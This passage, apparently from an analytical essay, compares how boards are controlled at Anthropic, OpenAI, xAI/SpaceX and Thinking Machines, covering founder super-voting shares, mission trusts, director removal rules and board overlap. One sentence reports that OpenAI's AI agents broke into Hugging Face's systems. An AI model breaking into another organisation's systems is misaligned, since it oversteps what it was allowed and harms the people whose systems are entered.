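Founder LLC's first members are the two Amodeis, Christopher Olah, Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Tom Brown. The seven decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so any four of them can direct 50.1% of the general vote.

If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share generally follows the Class A vote, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Suppose three founders support a board candidate, three oppose and one abstains. If Class A holders vote 60% to 40% in favor, the Class F votes split the same way, and the candidate wins with 60% of the total. A deadlock among the founders is therefore the only ordinary case in which other shareholders can decide a seat.

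Even then the founders would have some influence, because they also own Class A shares. Amazon, Google and the Public Benefit Fund together hold about a third of the company. If all their shares are Class N, the founders have around 15% of the Class A votes. The founders' 1.7 billion shares also outnumber those the public bought in the offering. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei also votes shares owned by two charities. As the founders give their stock away, others will have more say in a deadlock.

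The rule gives the founders a good reason to settle their differences in private. A minority of three might prefer a poor compromise to letting mutual funds choose a director. The rule also prevents any founder from acting alone, unlike the arrangement Musk proposed at OpenAI in 2017. But Popular AI describes the requirement as a majority of the "continuing founders", so the number who must agree falls as founders leave.

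| Co-founders still in Founder LLC | Founders needed to direct Class F |
|---|---|
| 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |

If only three founders were left, two of them could elect three directors. If the Amodei siblings were among the remaining founders, they could do this without anyone else's consent.

Class F ends once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. It has no expiry date, so founder control could last for decades if three founders stay. According to the amended filing, the seven will "initially" be the LLC's only members, which suggests that others could join. But in Lichtenberg's description of how Class F ends, only the original founders count toward the three.

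### Three-year terms after the founders

When Class F ends, Class A holders will elect the directors in the three general seats themselves. The board will then also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story. Companies once used such staggered boards mainly to resist hostile takeovers. Since 2000, most large American companies have moved to electing every director each year, which makes a board more responsive to shareholders.

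The change to longer terms would slow down a buyer who wanted control. Suppose the three general seats came up for election in different years, and someone bought every Class A share after the founders had left. The buyer could win one seat a year and would need three annual meetings to win all three. As long as the Trust elects the other four of the seven directors, the buyer could not win a majority even with shorter terms.

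The three-year terms would matter much more if the Trust's rights had also ended. On a board of seven with groups of two, two and three, a buyer would need two annual meetings to win four seats, but only one if all the seats came up together. The terms therefore look like a backup defense for a time when neither the founders nor the Trust can block a takeover. Anthropic has long worried about powerful AI falling into authoritarian hands, so it has a better reason than most companies to want that delay. But the terms would also protect mediocre directors from shareholders with ordinary complaints.

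Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. That is a fair reading of the votes, because no other holder would be guaranteed a majority of any kind. The quality of the trustees therefore becomes more important over time, especially because they can renew their one-year terms without limit.

### What "controlled company" status allows

Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to have independent directors in certain roles, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has most of the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board, according to KSL. For example, its nominating and governance committee no longer has to be fully independent, and Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the board's chair, on the committee.

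Daniela Amodei's seat on the committee matters for the Trust as well as for shareholders. Under the final prospectus, trustees must notify the committee before they appoint a new trustee, so she will normally learn who is about to join the body that elects most of the directors who supervise her and her brother. The notice requirement does not let the committee block an appointment, and Anthropic's directors already had a right to be consulted about trustees before the offering. Still, it is odd that management may sit on this committee because of the Trust, which is meant to be independent of management. Anthropic could give up the exemption without weakening the Trust.

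### Can the founders and employees overrule the Trust?

Mowshowitz also concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, but they cannot do so on ordinary board decisions. If the Trust's four directors vote to delay a model and the founders' three vote to release it, the release is delayed without a shareholder vote. To reverse that decision, employees would have to leave or threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, and they could do that without owning any shares.

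His reading makes more sense as a claim about changing or ending the Trust's rights. Whether it is correct depends on the voting rights of Class E, the employees' stock. The cover of the filing limits its vote to "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as "specified protections", and neither phrase mentions the Trust. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employees would cast tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues.

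The charter's history supports Mowshowitz, however. When Anthropic was private, the Trust's rights could change if the founders and two groups of preferred stockholders agreed, or if enough of the voting stock did. The offering removed the preferred stock, so the old rule for separate votes had to change. Employees are a natural replacement for the investors as the group that must agree with the founders. Giving employees that role would also explain why Anthropic left the co-founders out of Class E, since a second approval adds little if the same people can give both.

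Under the October draft, Anthropic would create Class E on completion of the offering. The November amendment moved this to immediately before completion. According to the filing, the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, which leaves room for exceptions. Together, these details make Mowshowitz's reading likely, but they do not establish which changes employees can approve or how large a majority they need.

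An override would also need a legal route around the Trust, whose four directors could refuse to propose a charter amendment and whose class of stock would normally have to consent to one. It would be simpler to leave the charter alone and transfer the Class T share to another holder. *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* notes that the private charter called its test for changing the Trust's rights the "Transfer Approval Threshold", which suggests that the charter's drafters had transfers in mind.

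According to KSL, Anthropic's filing covers the possibility that someone with no duty to the company's mission gains control of the Class T stock, and describes such provisions as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose, but this is weak protection because a public benefit corporation's directors have wide discretion and the new holder would choose most of them.

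Investors would have had a financial motive to remove a cautious Trust, and a few large funds could have agreed to do so privately. If employees have replaced investors in this role, a vote would be hard to organize in secret. Anthropic had around 3,000 employees in May 2026, according to Palazzolo, and many of them presumably care about its mission.

But employees depend on the founders for their jobs and often own stock, so they are not an independent check in the way outside investors were. OpenAI's staff sided almost unanimously with their chief executive within a few days. Anthropic's employees might well show the same loyalty in a dispute serious enough for the founders to want the Trust gone. If Anthropic had kept its old alternative test, approval by 85% of the general voting stock, the founders would have needed about 70% of Class A votes in addition to their own 50.1%. That would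 have given outside shareholders real power to protect the Trust or help abolish it.

The founders' block of votes can also protect the Trust, because hostile shareholders ordinarily cannot pass a charter amendment that the founders oppose. For now, the founders are the Trust's best defense against public-market investors, though they are also the people most able to organize its removal.

### The arguments over the design

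Anthropic's main argument is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* adds the practical reason that, without extra votes, the founders' small stake would give them limited influence among public shareholders. The founders' pledges to give away 80% of their stock strengthen this argument, because they would then have only about 3% of the Class A votes. Without Class F, they would have had to choose between keeping control and honoring their pledges.

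This is a good argument for separating votes from wealth, but it does not show that these seven people should have the votes. Anthropic could have given the extra votes to the Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake. The founders know the technology and the company far better than the trustees do, but they also run the company, so they would be judging their own work.

Lichtenberg writes that large investors have opposed unequal voting rights for years but keep buying the shares. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock. Data from the finance professor Jay Ritter show that since 1980, technology companies with unequal votes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. That weakens the claim that such structures usually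 cost investors money. But high returns don't show that a company was careful, and unequal votes may not have caused them, since the most promising companies may also be the ones whose founders can demand control.

The law professor Jesse Fried raised a different concern about bodies that protect a mission. He told Fortune (2026) that the people in charge of the mission at Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever owned, could do what they liked however much it hurt Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed". He called the arrangement ill-considered. Several American states sold pension fund holdings in Unilever worth almost $1 billion.

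Fried's objection applies in part to the Trust. Public shareholders would bear the cost if the Trust's directors gave up profit for safety, and they cannot replace those directors or the trustees. The likely override addresses Fried's worry about removal, but it gives that power to insiders rather than public shareholders. Critics such as Stein-Perlman have feared the opposite, that the Trust would be too easy to remove. The same rule cannot satisfy both sides, and a company that expects its products to endanger the public has good reason to accept more of the risk Fried describes.

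The listing gave shareholders a little more power in court. Those with at least $2 million worth of stock, about 24,100 shares at the offering price, can now sue over how directors balance profit and mission. Such a suit would be hard to win, whether the shareholders thought the company too cautious or too reckless.

ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) argues that the filing leaves the company "wiggle room" on its mission, and that pressure to deliver profits will now test that mission. Class F blocks the usual form of that pressure by preventing shareholders from voting the founders out, but Anthropic still needs money. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale, and had about $70.7 billion in commitments due in the twelve months after September 30, part of roughly $900 billion in commitments over a much longer period,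 nearly all for computing. Revenue may cover much of this, but if it falls short, Anthropic will have to raise more from investors, who have almost no votes but can refuse to buy shares.

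## OpenAI since 2025: a foundation that elects every director and shares most of them

Since October 28, 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has had the right to choose every director of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation (PBC) that runs the ChatGPT business. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they would hold most of the votes if the Foundation considered replacing that board. Anthropic's Trust elects only four of the company's seven directors, but its trustees do not sit on the board.

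### What the nonprofit kept

OpenAI had first planned to end the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it proposed that a new PBC would run the business while the nonprofit pursued charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have had only the powers of a minority shareholder, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). Not For Private Gain, a coalition that includes legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee, campaigned against the plan.

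The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the restructuring for about a year, and had leverage because they supervise charities. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control and made about 20 commitments, and neither attorney general objected to the final deal.

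When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The deal ended the caps on investors' profits. The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at closing, which put the whole company at about $500 billion. If the number of shares stayed the same, the company would have to be worth more than roughly $5 trillion for the Foundation to receive the extra shares.

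The Foundation can fill the whole board with 26% of the equity because it alone holds OpenAI Class N, a class of stock with the exclusive right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. (It has no connection with Anthropic Class N, the non-voting stock that Amazon and Google own.)

### Two ways to remove a director

OpenAI's statement that the Foundation can replace directors "at any time" is true but incomplete. In a memorandum signed with OpenAI, the California Attorney General (2025) described the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole", but did not use that word in the clause on removing them. The Delaware summary has the same omission.

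Not For Private Gain cites a provision in OpenAI Group's charter that lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Ordinary shareholders would not have this power under Delaware's default rule on class seats.

The other shareholders would find this power hard to use. The Foundation's ordinary shares count in the vote, so the others must be almost unanimous if the Foundation opposes them. The table assumes that every share carries one vote.

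| Foundation's share of the votes | Share of all other votes needed to remove a director |
|---|---|
| 26% | 90% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 10% | 74% |

At closing, opponents of the Foundation could not have won such a vote without Microsoft, because the other shareholders held only 47% of the stock. Even with Microsoft's support, they would have needed about 84% of the other shareholders' stock.

The other shareholders would also gain little from succeeding. OpenAI Group's board now has nine members, so they could remove three in a year, but the Foundation would then choose the replacements. Not For Private Gain warns that shareholders could remove directors who seemed too devoted to the mission. That is a real weakness, since directors who know that investors can organize a dismissal may become more careful about annoying them. But investors cannot gain control of the board this way, because they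 cannot appoint anyone.

### Who could end the Foundation's rights

Under the California memorandum, only the Foundation's board can decide to give up OpenAI Class N. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval for several changes that could weaken the Class N rights indirectly, including issuing more OpenAI Class N shares, selling the company, and amending its charter or bylaws in a way that singles out OpenAI Class N for harm. It generally needs the same approval to create or issue other stock that votes on directors, but it can issue Class B stock without approval to pay for an acquisition. Doing so would not affect the Foundation's right to appoint directors but could dilute its vote against removing them.

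These rules protect the Foundation well against hostile shareholders but much less against its own directors. To weaken OpenAI Class N, OpenAI Group's board would propose a charter amendment and the Foundation's board would approve it. The same nine people fill every seat on OpenAI Group's board and a large majority of seats on the Foundation's. Anthropic's Trust seems more exposed than the Foundation to a supermajority of other stockholders.

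California added an outside check by requiring the Foundation to give the state's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to any material reduction in OpenAI Class N's rights. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The attorney general has no veto under the memorandum and would probably have to go to court to stop a change, but three weeks is long enough to prepare the request.

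Not For Private Gain suggests a less flattering purpose for OpenAI's Class N shares. If most of the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the company, the shares mainly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The coalition cites a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit while it faced an unsolicited takeover bid from Elon Musk. Such shares can keep out a profit-seeking buyer or keep a comfortable board in place, depending on who controls the Foundation.

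### The two boards

At closing, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter also joined OpenAI Group's board. Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release. The agreements with the attorneys general require the committee's chair to stay off OpenAI Group's board. Kolter may attend meetings of that board and its committees as an observer, and must receive the information its directors regularly get and anything else they receive about safety and security.

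| Date | Foundation directors | OpenAI Group directors | On the Foundation's board only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing, October 2025 | 9 | 8 | Kolter |
| After Larry Summers left, November 2025 | 8 | 7 | Kolter |
| After two bankers joined, July 2026 | 10 | 9 | Kolter |
| After Paul Christiano joined, September 2026 | 11 | 9 | Kolter and Christiano |

The nine shared directors are Sam Altman, the chief executive; Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards; Adam D'Angelo, who was on the board that dismissed Altman in 2023; Sue Desmond-Hellmann; the retired general Paul Nakasone; the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi; the lawyer Nicole Seligman; David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank; and Robin Vince, chief executive of the financial company BNY. The OpenAI Foundation appointed Vélez and Vince to both boards.

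The agreements also gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. It met this requirement on September 9, 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, by appointing Christiano. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust. He is also a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board and a member of the safety committee, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He remains an adviser at the US government's AI testing center, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

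OpenAI seems to have changed its plan for this seat. The California memorandum refers to a "current" Foundation director who would serve only on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI wrote that a second director would "transition" to that role. Both phrases suggest that someone would leave OpenAI Group's board. Instead, OpenAI recruited someone new and kept every shared director on both boards.

*OpenAI Report Card*, an October 2026 assessment by critics of the company, says the appointment met the requirement but calls it the "bare minimum". It also suggests a public relations motive, because the appointment came soon after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The timing looks convenient, but Not For Private Gain had asked in 2025 for a new director with relevant expertise, and few people have more than Christiano.

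### A vote to replace the company's board

If OpenAI Group's board approved the release of a model that Kolter and Christiano thought was dangerous, they could first try to stop the release through the safety committee. But if they no longer trusted the company's directors with such decisions, they might ask the Foundation to replace them.

The Foundation would act through its own board. If all eleven directors attend and a simple majority is enough, the motion needs six votes. Kolter and Christiano have two, so the other four must come from directors who also sit on the board they are voting to replace, and who may have voted for the release.

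If the shared directors vote on the replacement as they did on the release, the result depends on how divided they were over the release.

| OpenAI Group's vote on the release | Shared directors who want replacements | With Kolter and Christiano | Result at the Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | 0 | 2 | Fails, 2 to 9 |
| 7 to 2 | 2 | 4 | Fails, 4 to 7 |
| 6 to 3 | 3 | 5 | Fails, 5 to 6 |
| 5 to 4 | 4 | 6 | Passes, 6 to 5 |

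The two separate directors can therefore change the outcome only if the company's board has split five to four. Kolter could not have done even this alone, because the Foundation had ten directors before Christiano joined, and Kolter and four dissenters would have been one vote short of a majority. Adding Christiano as an eleventh director also gave the separate directors slightly more power than the move OpenAI had described, in which an existing director would have left OpenAI Group's board. That would have left the Foundation with ten directors and the company with eight. If the company's board had then voted five to three for a release, the three dissenters and the two separate directors could only have tied the Foundation's vote at five to five.

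Even the five-to-four case overstates the separate directors' power. Someone who votes to delay a model may think the majority made an honest mistake and see no reason to dismiss five colleagues over it. The dissenters would also have to keep working with those colleagues, because a director who loses a seat at OpenAI Group keeps the one at the Foundation. If one of the six then changed sides, as Ilya Sutskever did in 2023, the five could vote themselves back onto the Group's board.

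The Foundation would also need replacements ready. If it removed five of OpenAI Group's nine directors, the remaining four would normally be too few to hold a valid meeting. The search would be harder without a chief executive, and the Foundation still had none in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The coalition also found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

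If the nine shared directors attended the meeting but abstained from voting on their own removal, Kolter and Christiano could probably decide the matter alone. The California memorandum does not require them to abstain. It requires OpenAI to have a conflict of interest policy, whose details OpenAI has not published. It also requires shared directors to take annual training on their duties to each board, which can help them notice a conflict but does not stop them from voting.

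Directors who sit only on the Foundation's board would need six of its eleven seats to outvote those who also sit on OpenAI Group's board, if the shared directors voted together. For that to happen, four of the current shared directors would have to leave the Group's board or be replaced at the Foundation by people who had never served on the Group's board.

### Dismissing the chief executive

A safety dispute might be more about Altman than about the board. In 2023 a simple majority of the nonprofit's directors could dismiss him. Under bylaws adopted in October 2025, dismissing him takes the votes of two thirds of OpenAI Group's nonemployee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). The finding comes from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who was an expert witness for Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

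Altman is the only employee on the board, so the other eight directors would decide whether to fire him. Six would have to vote for it, so any three could block it.

The Foundation's power to remove directors offers a way around this rule, and the two separate directors, Kolter and Christiano, could matter here. If four of the eight nonemployee directors want to dismiss Altman and four want to keep him, OpenAI Group's board cannot dismiss him. At the Foundation, however, the four opponents could join Kolter and Christiano, outvote the other five directors, including Altman, and remove his defenders from the company's board. With new directors in those seats, the opponents could then reach two thirds.

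This would be an extraordinary step, and OpenAI's staff and investors might resist it as they did in 2023. But because it is possible, the bylaw has not made Altman's position completely secure. The Foundation's power can also matter even though it shares most of its directors, as long as those directors disagree with each other.

### The case for sharing directors

OpenAI argues that shared membership ensures that the mission and commercial success "advance together" and avoids "fragmented governance". Critics usually give this argument less attention than it deserves. A director who attends OpenAI Group's meetings hears about problems early and in detail. A fully separate Foundation board would depend on reports whose contents the company's executives would partly control.

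Two separate boards could also give executives contradictory instructions or blame each other when something went wrong. OpenAI has reason to fear another public fight over control like the one in 2023.

But OpenAI could get much of this benefit without giving shared directors a majority. Kolter and Christiano can attend OpenAI Group's meetings as observers, and the agreement with California gives Kolter the right to receive the board's information. If that is enough for Kolter, who oversees safety, it should be enough for other Foundation directors. OpenAI could keep three or four shared directors to coordinate the boards and let the rest observe.

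The Foundation's directors owe their loyalty to its mission and the public. OpenAI Group's directors have a PBC's usual balancing duty, except that on safety and security they may consider only the mission. A director who sits on both boards should therefore apply the same standard on each in a safety dispute. The two roles conflict more in areas such as lobbying, where Not For Private Gain notes that the mission-only rule does not explicitly apply.

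Even if the standard is identical, a director who has decided that a model is safe enough is unlikely to decide a week later, on the same evidence, that everyone who agreed should lose their seat. A second board is useful mainly because different people review the decision, but nine of the eleven votes belong to directors who sit on both boards. Not For Private Gain said that the power to choose and remove directors would be "effectively meaningless" if the shared directors were loyal primarily to the company.

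Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, thinks the final deal protects the mission better than earlier proposals did. But she told Stokel-Walker (*As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026) that because so many directors serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

The Foundation has its own reason to welcome those profits. At the end of 2025 its shares were worth about $140.2 billion and its warrant for further shares another $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Not For Private Gain fears that the warrant in particular rewards speed. Adding more separate directors would not remove this temptation, because they would face it too. The money would go to charity rather than to the directors, so the incentive is less crude than an executive's bonus. But it may also be easier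 to rationalize, since directors can tell themselves that a profitable release will pay for medical research.

Some shared directors also have business interests connected to OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* cites a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, whose stock Altman and D'Angelo personally held, and Taylor's company Sierra, which is an OpenAI partner. Not For Private Gain adds that the companies run by Vélez and Vince are significant customers. These ties are not equally serious, because a stockholder in a supplier may gain far more from OpenAI's faster growth than a bank's chief executive would from a model released a month early.

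The agreements require a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, but that board itself decides who qualifies. Eight of its nine members are not employees, so the requirement is easy to meet if outside business ties do not count. The Foundation would be a natural choice to judge independence instead, but it has mostly the same directors.

Taylor gave critics another reason for concern when he testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The question was only about research staff, so it would be unfair to treat his answer as a full account of the Foundation's job. But he chairs both boards, and the plan that OpenAI abandoned would have turned the nonprofit into a grantmaker.

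The attorneys general partly make up for the lack of separation. Not For Private Gain argues that they could intervene if the Foundation's directors failed to remove company directors who were undermining the mission. Members of one Foundation committee must also be available to meet the California attorney general's office twice a year. Kolter and Christiano's dissent might therefore matter even if they lost a vote nine to two, because a recorded objection from two safety experts would give an attorney general a good reason to ask questions.

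### Plans for a public offering

OpenAI has been preparing to sell shares to the public but had set no date by early December 2026. It submitted confidential paperwork to the US securities regulator in June (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In July it added the two bankers to its boards, which *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked to a possible listing in 2027. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, then told staff that the company would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, August 2026).

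Altman was more cautious, and in September he ruled out a 2026 listing because of work on safety and alignment, calling it an "ill-advised moment" to go public (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). On November 4 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Two weeks later Altman repeated that OpenAI would go public at some point but gave no timetable, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (East Money, 2026).

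None of this has yet changed who elects the directors. In September, the coalition Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI Group had not amended its charter since the restructuring. It asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N shares and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive a public offering.

OpenAI could sell ordinary shares to the public without changing its Class N shares, and the Foundation could keep appointing every director, much as Anthropic's Trust kept its four seats. If the new shares carried any vote on electing directors, OpenAI Group would need the Foundation's written approval to sell them. If the Foundation kept appointing every director, OpenAI's public shareholders would be in a weaker position than Anthropic's in one respect, because Anthropic's Class A holders take part in the vote for three seats.

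But if the new shares carried a vote on removing directors, the sale would make directors easier to remove. If the Foundation's share of the votes fell from 26% to 20%, its opponents would need 83% of the other votes instead of 90%, though they still couldn't fill the empty seats. The Foundation could prevent this by insisting that the public shares carry no vote on directors, or that removals require a larger majority, and it will have the most bargaining power to do so before the offering. The Foundation's board would make that decision, and nine of its eleven directors also have to make the offering a success.

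## xAI and Thinking Machines: boards controlled by a founder

OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a mission body the right to elect most of the company's directors. At two other AI developers, a founder has the final say. Elon Musk controls xAI, which makes the Grok models, through his votes as a shareholder of its parent company, SpaceX. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, reportedly controls her startup, Thinking Machines Lab, through her vote as a director.

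### How xAI stopped being a benefit corporation

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, that state's version of a PBC. Its purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment", according to The Decoder. Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and to publish a report. On paper this was stricter than Delaware's rule, which requires only a statement to stockholders every two years.

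xAI gave up the status in May 2024, after a little over a year, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. The public learned of it in 2025, when CNBC reported on records that an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had found. The group accused xAI of using the status for publicity. Dailymotion, summarizing CNBC's story, adds that xAI never published an impact report. In May 2025 Musk's lawyer was still calling xAI a public benefit corporation in the lawsuit that accused OpenAI of abandoning its mission for profit.

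Keeping its benefit corporation status might not have changed much at xAI, because directors of a benefit corporation have wide discretion and a controlling founder can choose them. But it matters that xAI could drop the status easily. It had no mission body to ask, whereas OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval for charter changes that target the Foundation's special stock.

xAI then merged with X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in March 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired the combined business on February 2, 2026. SpaceX's first amended prospectus describes both deals as transactions between entities under common control. Since then, the board that matters for Grok has been SpaceX's.

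### Who elects SpaceX's directors

SpaceX went public in June 2026, selling about 639 million Class A shares at $135 each, according to SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026). Its preferred stock converted to common stock at the same time. Each Class A share has one vote and each Class B share has ten.

The charter also gives Class B holders the sole right to elect 51% of the directors, rounded up to the next whole number, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a June 2026 version of its offering document. Class A and Class B holders elect the rest together. Musk has a large majority in both votes.

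| Who elects them | Directors just after the offering | Musk's share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Class B | Musk, Gwynne Shotwell, Antonio Gracias, Donald Harrison, Luke Nosek | 91.6% |
| Classes A and B together | Ira Ehrenpreis, Randy Glein, Steve Jurvetson, Roelof Botha | 82.3% |

Botha joined on June 16 (Gibson, *Roelof Botha joins SpaceX board*, 2026), which brought the board to nine. Harrison, a Google executive, later resigned, reportedly without any disagreement with the company (Free Press Journal, *SpaceX Board Member Donald Harrison Resigns After 11 Years*, 2026). A similar vacancy left Anthropic's Trust without its working majority, but this one doesn't weaken Musk's control, because he also elects the other directors and can fill the empty seat himself.

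Under the 51% rule, Class B holders elect a majority of directors however large the board becomes. They elect five directors on a board of nine (51% is 4.59) and would elect eight on a board of 15. When Musk asked for four of seven seats at OpenAI in 2017, he expected to lose his majority as the board grew, but SpaceX's charter prevents such a loss.

Only a majority of the Class B vote can remove Musk as a director, chair or chief executive. The Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* explains that this goes further than the unequal voting shares at companies such as Facebook, where the board normally keeps formal authority to dismiss the chief executive, even if the founder can block it in practice. Even if SpaceX's other directors all wanted Musk to go, they could not dismiss him. He could remove all of them by written consent, without a meeting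 or notice.

### How much stock Musk needs

Musk has about 46% of SpaceX's stock, including shares he has not yet earned. In January 2026 the board granted him a billion Class B shares that will vest only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and establishes a colony of at least a million people on Mars. He can already vote these shares, which together with 302 million other restricted shares carry about a fifth of all votes.

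He would have a majority today without them, but they would become important if he sold his other stock. A Class B share normally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it, so Musk's sales of Class B stock would shrink that class. He would keep his majority of the class as long as he held more Class B shares than all the other holders combined, who had about 477 million at the time of the offering. The table's figures hold if the other holders keep those shares and Musk sells all his Class A stock before any Class B.

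| Musk's share of all stock | Share of the Class B vote | Share of the general vote | Directors he can elect alone, out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 92% | 82% | 9 |
| 10% | 73% | 45% | 5 |
| 5% | 58% | 28% | 5 |
| 3% | 45% | 19% | 0 |

The restricted shares are about 10% of the company. Musk could therefore sell every share he fully owns and still elect five of the nine directors, as long as he stayed employed there and kept the restricted shares. He would probably win the other four seats too, since many small shareholders never vote.

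The reserved seats are thus more durable than the ten votes per share. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) objected to them in a letter to SpaceX shortly before the offering, noting that Class B would elect 51% of the board as long as a single Class B share remained. The charter also lets holders pass Class B shares to family members without converting them, so control could outlast Musk. At Anthropic, by contrast, the founders lose their 50.1% of the general vote when too few of the original seven remain.

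### Investors on the board, but no investors' seats

Several of SpaceX's directors are professional investors, but no outside investor has a right to a seat. The company's agreement with Google, the investment firm Valor and other early backers helps them resell their shares. SpaceX doesn't mention any power to name directors in its description of the agreement.

The investors on the board also have close ties to Musk or his companies. Gracias runs Valor, which leases computing equipment to an xAI subsidiary under three contracts worth about $20.2 billion in total. Ehrenpreis is a director of Tesla, and Gracias and Jurvetson used to be. Gibson calls Botha a long-time ally of Musk.

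Before Botha joined as an independent director, SpaceX's board classified five of its eight directors as independent. The stock exchange judges independence mainly by a director's ties to the company, not by whether the director would vote against the shareholder who elected them and can remove them the same day. At a startup, the jointly chosen independent director at least needs the approval of both sides.

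SpaceX planned two board committees when it went public, one for audit and one for compensation and nominations, but neither was explicitly responsible for AI safety. The audit committee helps oversee compliance with laws and regulations, so it would presumably hear about a breach of an AI safety law. The full board oversees the company's most significant risks, for which management is directly responsible, so it would oversee the risk from a model that was legal but dangerous. The board can create more committees, and a safety committee might well give directors better information. But unless the charter protected that committee, its members would depend on Musk's votes for their seats.

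### Murati's extra votes

Thinking Machines gives its founder, Mira Murati, control through her vote on the board. In spring 2025 the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz was leading a $2 billion investment that would value the startup at $10 billion. Fortune (2025), citing The Information, reported that under the deal Murati's board vote would equal all the other directors' votes combined, plus one. Wikipedia's article *Thinking Machines Lab* says she has the deciding vote and adds that the founding shareholders' votes carry extra weight.

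If there are *n* other directors with one vote each, Murati has *n* + 1 of the 2*n* + 1 total votes, which is exactly the number needed for a majority.

| Other directors | Murati's votes | Total votes | Votes needed | Murati's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| 7 | 8 | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| 20 | 21 | 41 | 21 | 51% |

If the board has four other directors, Murati has five votes. If investors then get three more seats in return for several billion dollars, the other directors have seven votes and Murati has eight. Her share of the total falls toward half as the board grows but never reaches it. She scores 1 on the Shapley-Shubik index and everyone else scores 0, however many seats the investors hold.

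Murati's advantage lasts because the formula for her votes adjusts for each new director. If she always had five votes, she could outvote four other directors, but five could tie her and six could outvote her.

Murati's formula would have kept Sam Altman in his job when four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss him in 2023. He would have had six votes, and he and Greg Brockman would have won seven to four. Murati, who briefly replaced him, saw how quickly an ordinary board can remove its chief executive.

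She could still lose her extra votes if shareholders are able to remove her from the board, because only a director can cast a director's vote. The founders' weighted shares may prevent her removal, but only if their holders support her, and Thinking Machines' founders have already fallen out.

### Is it better for one person to decide?

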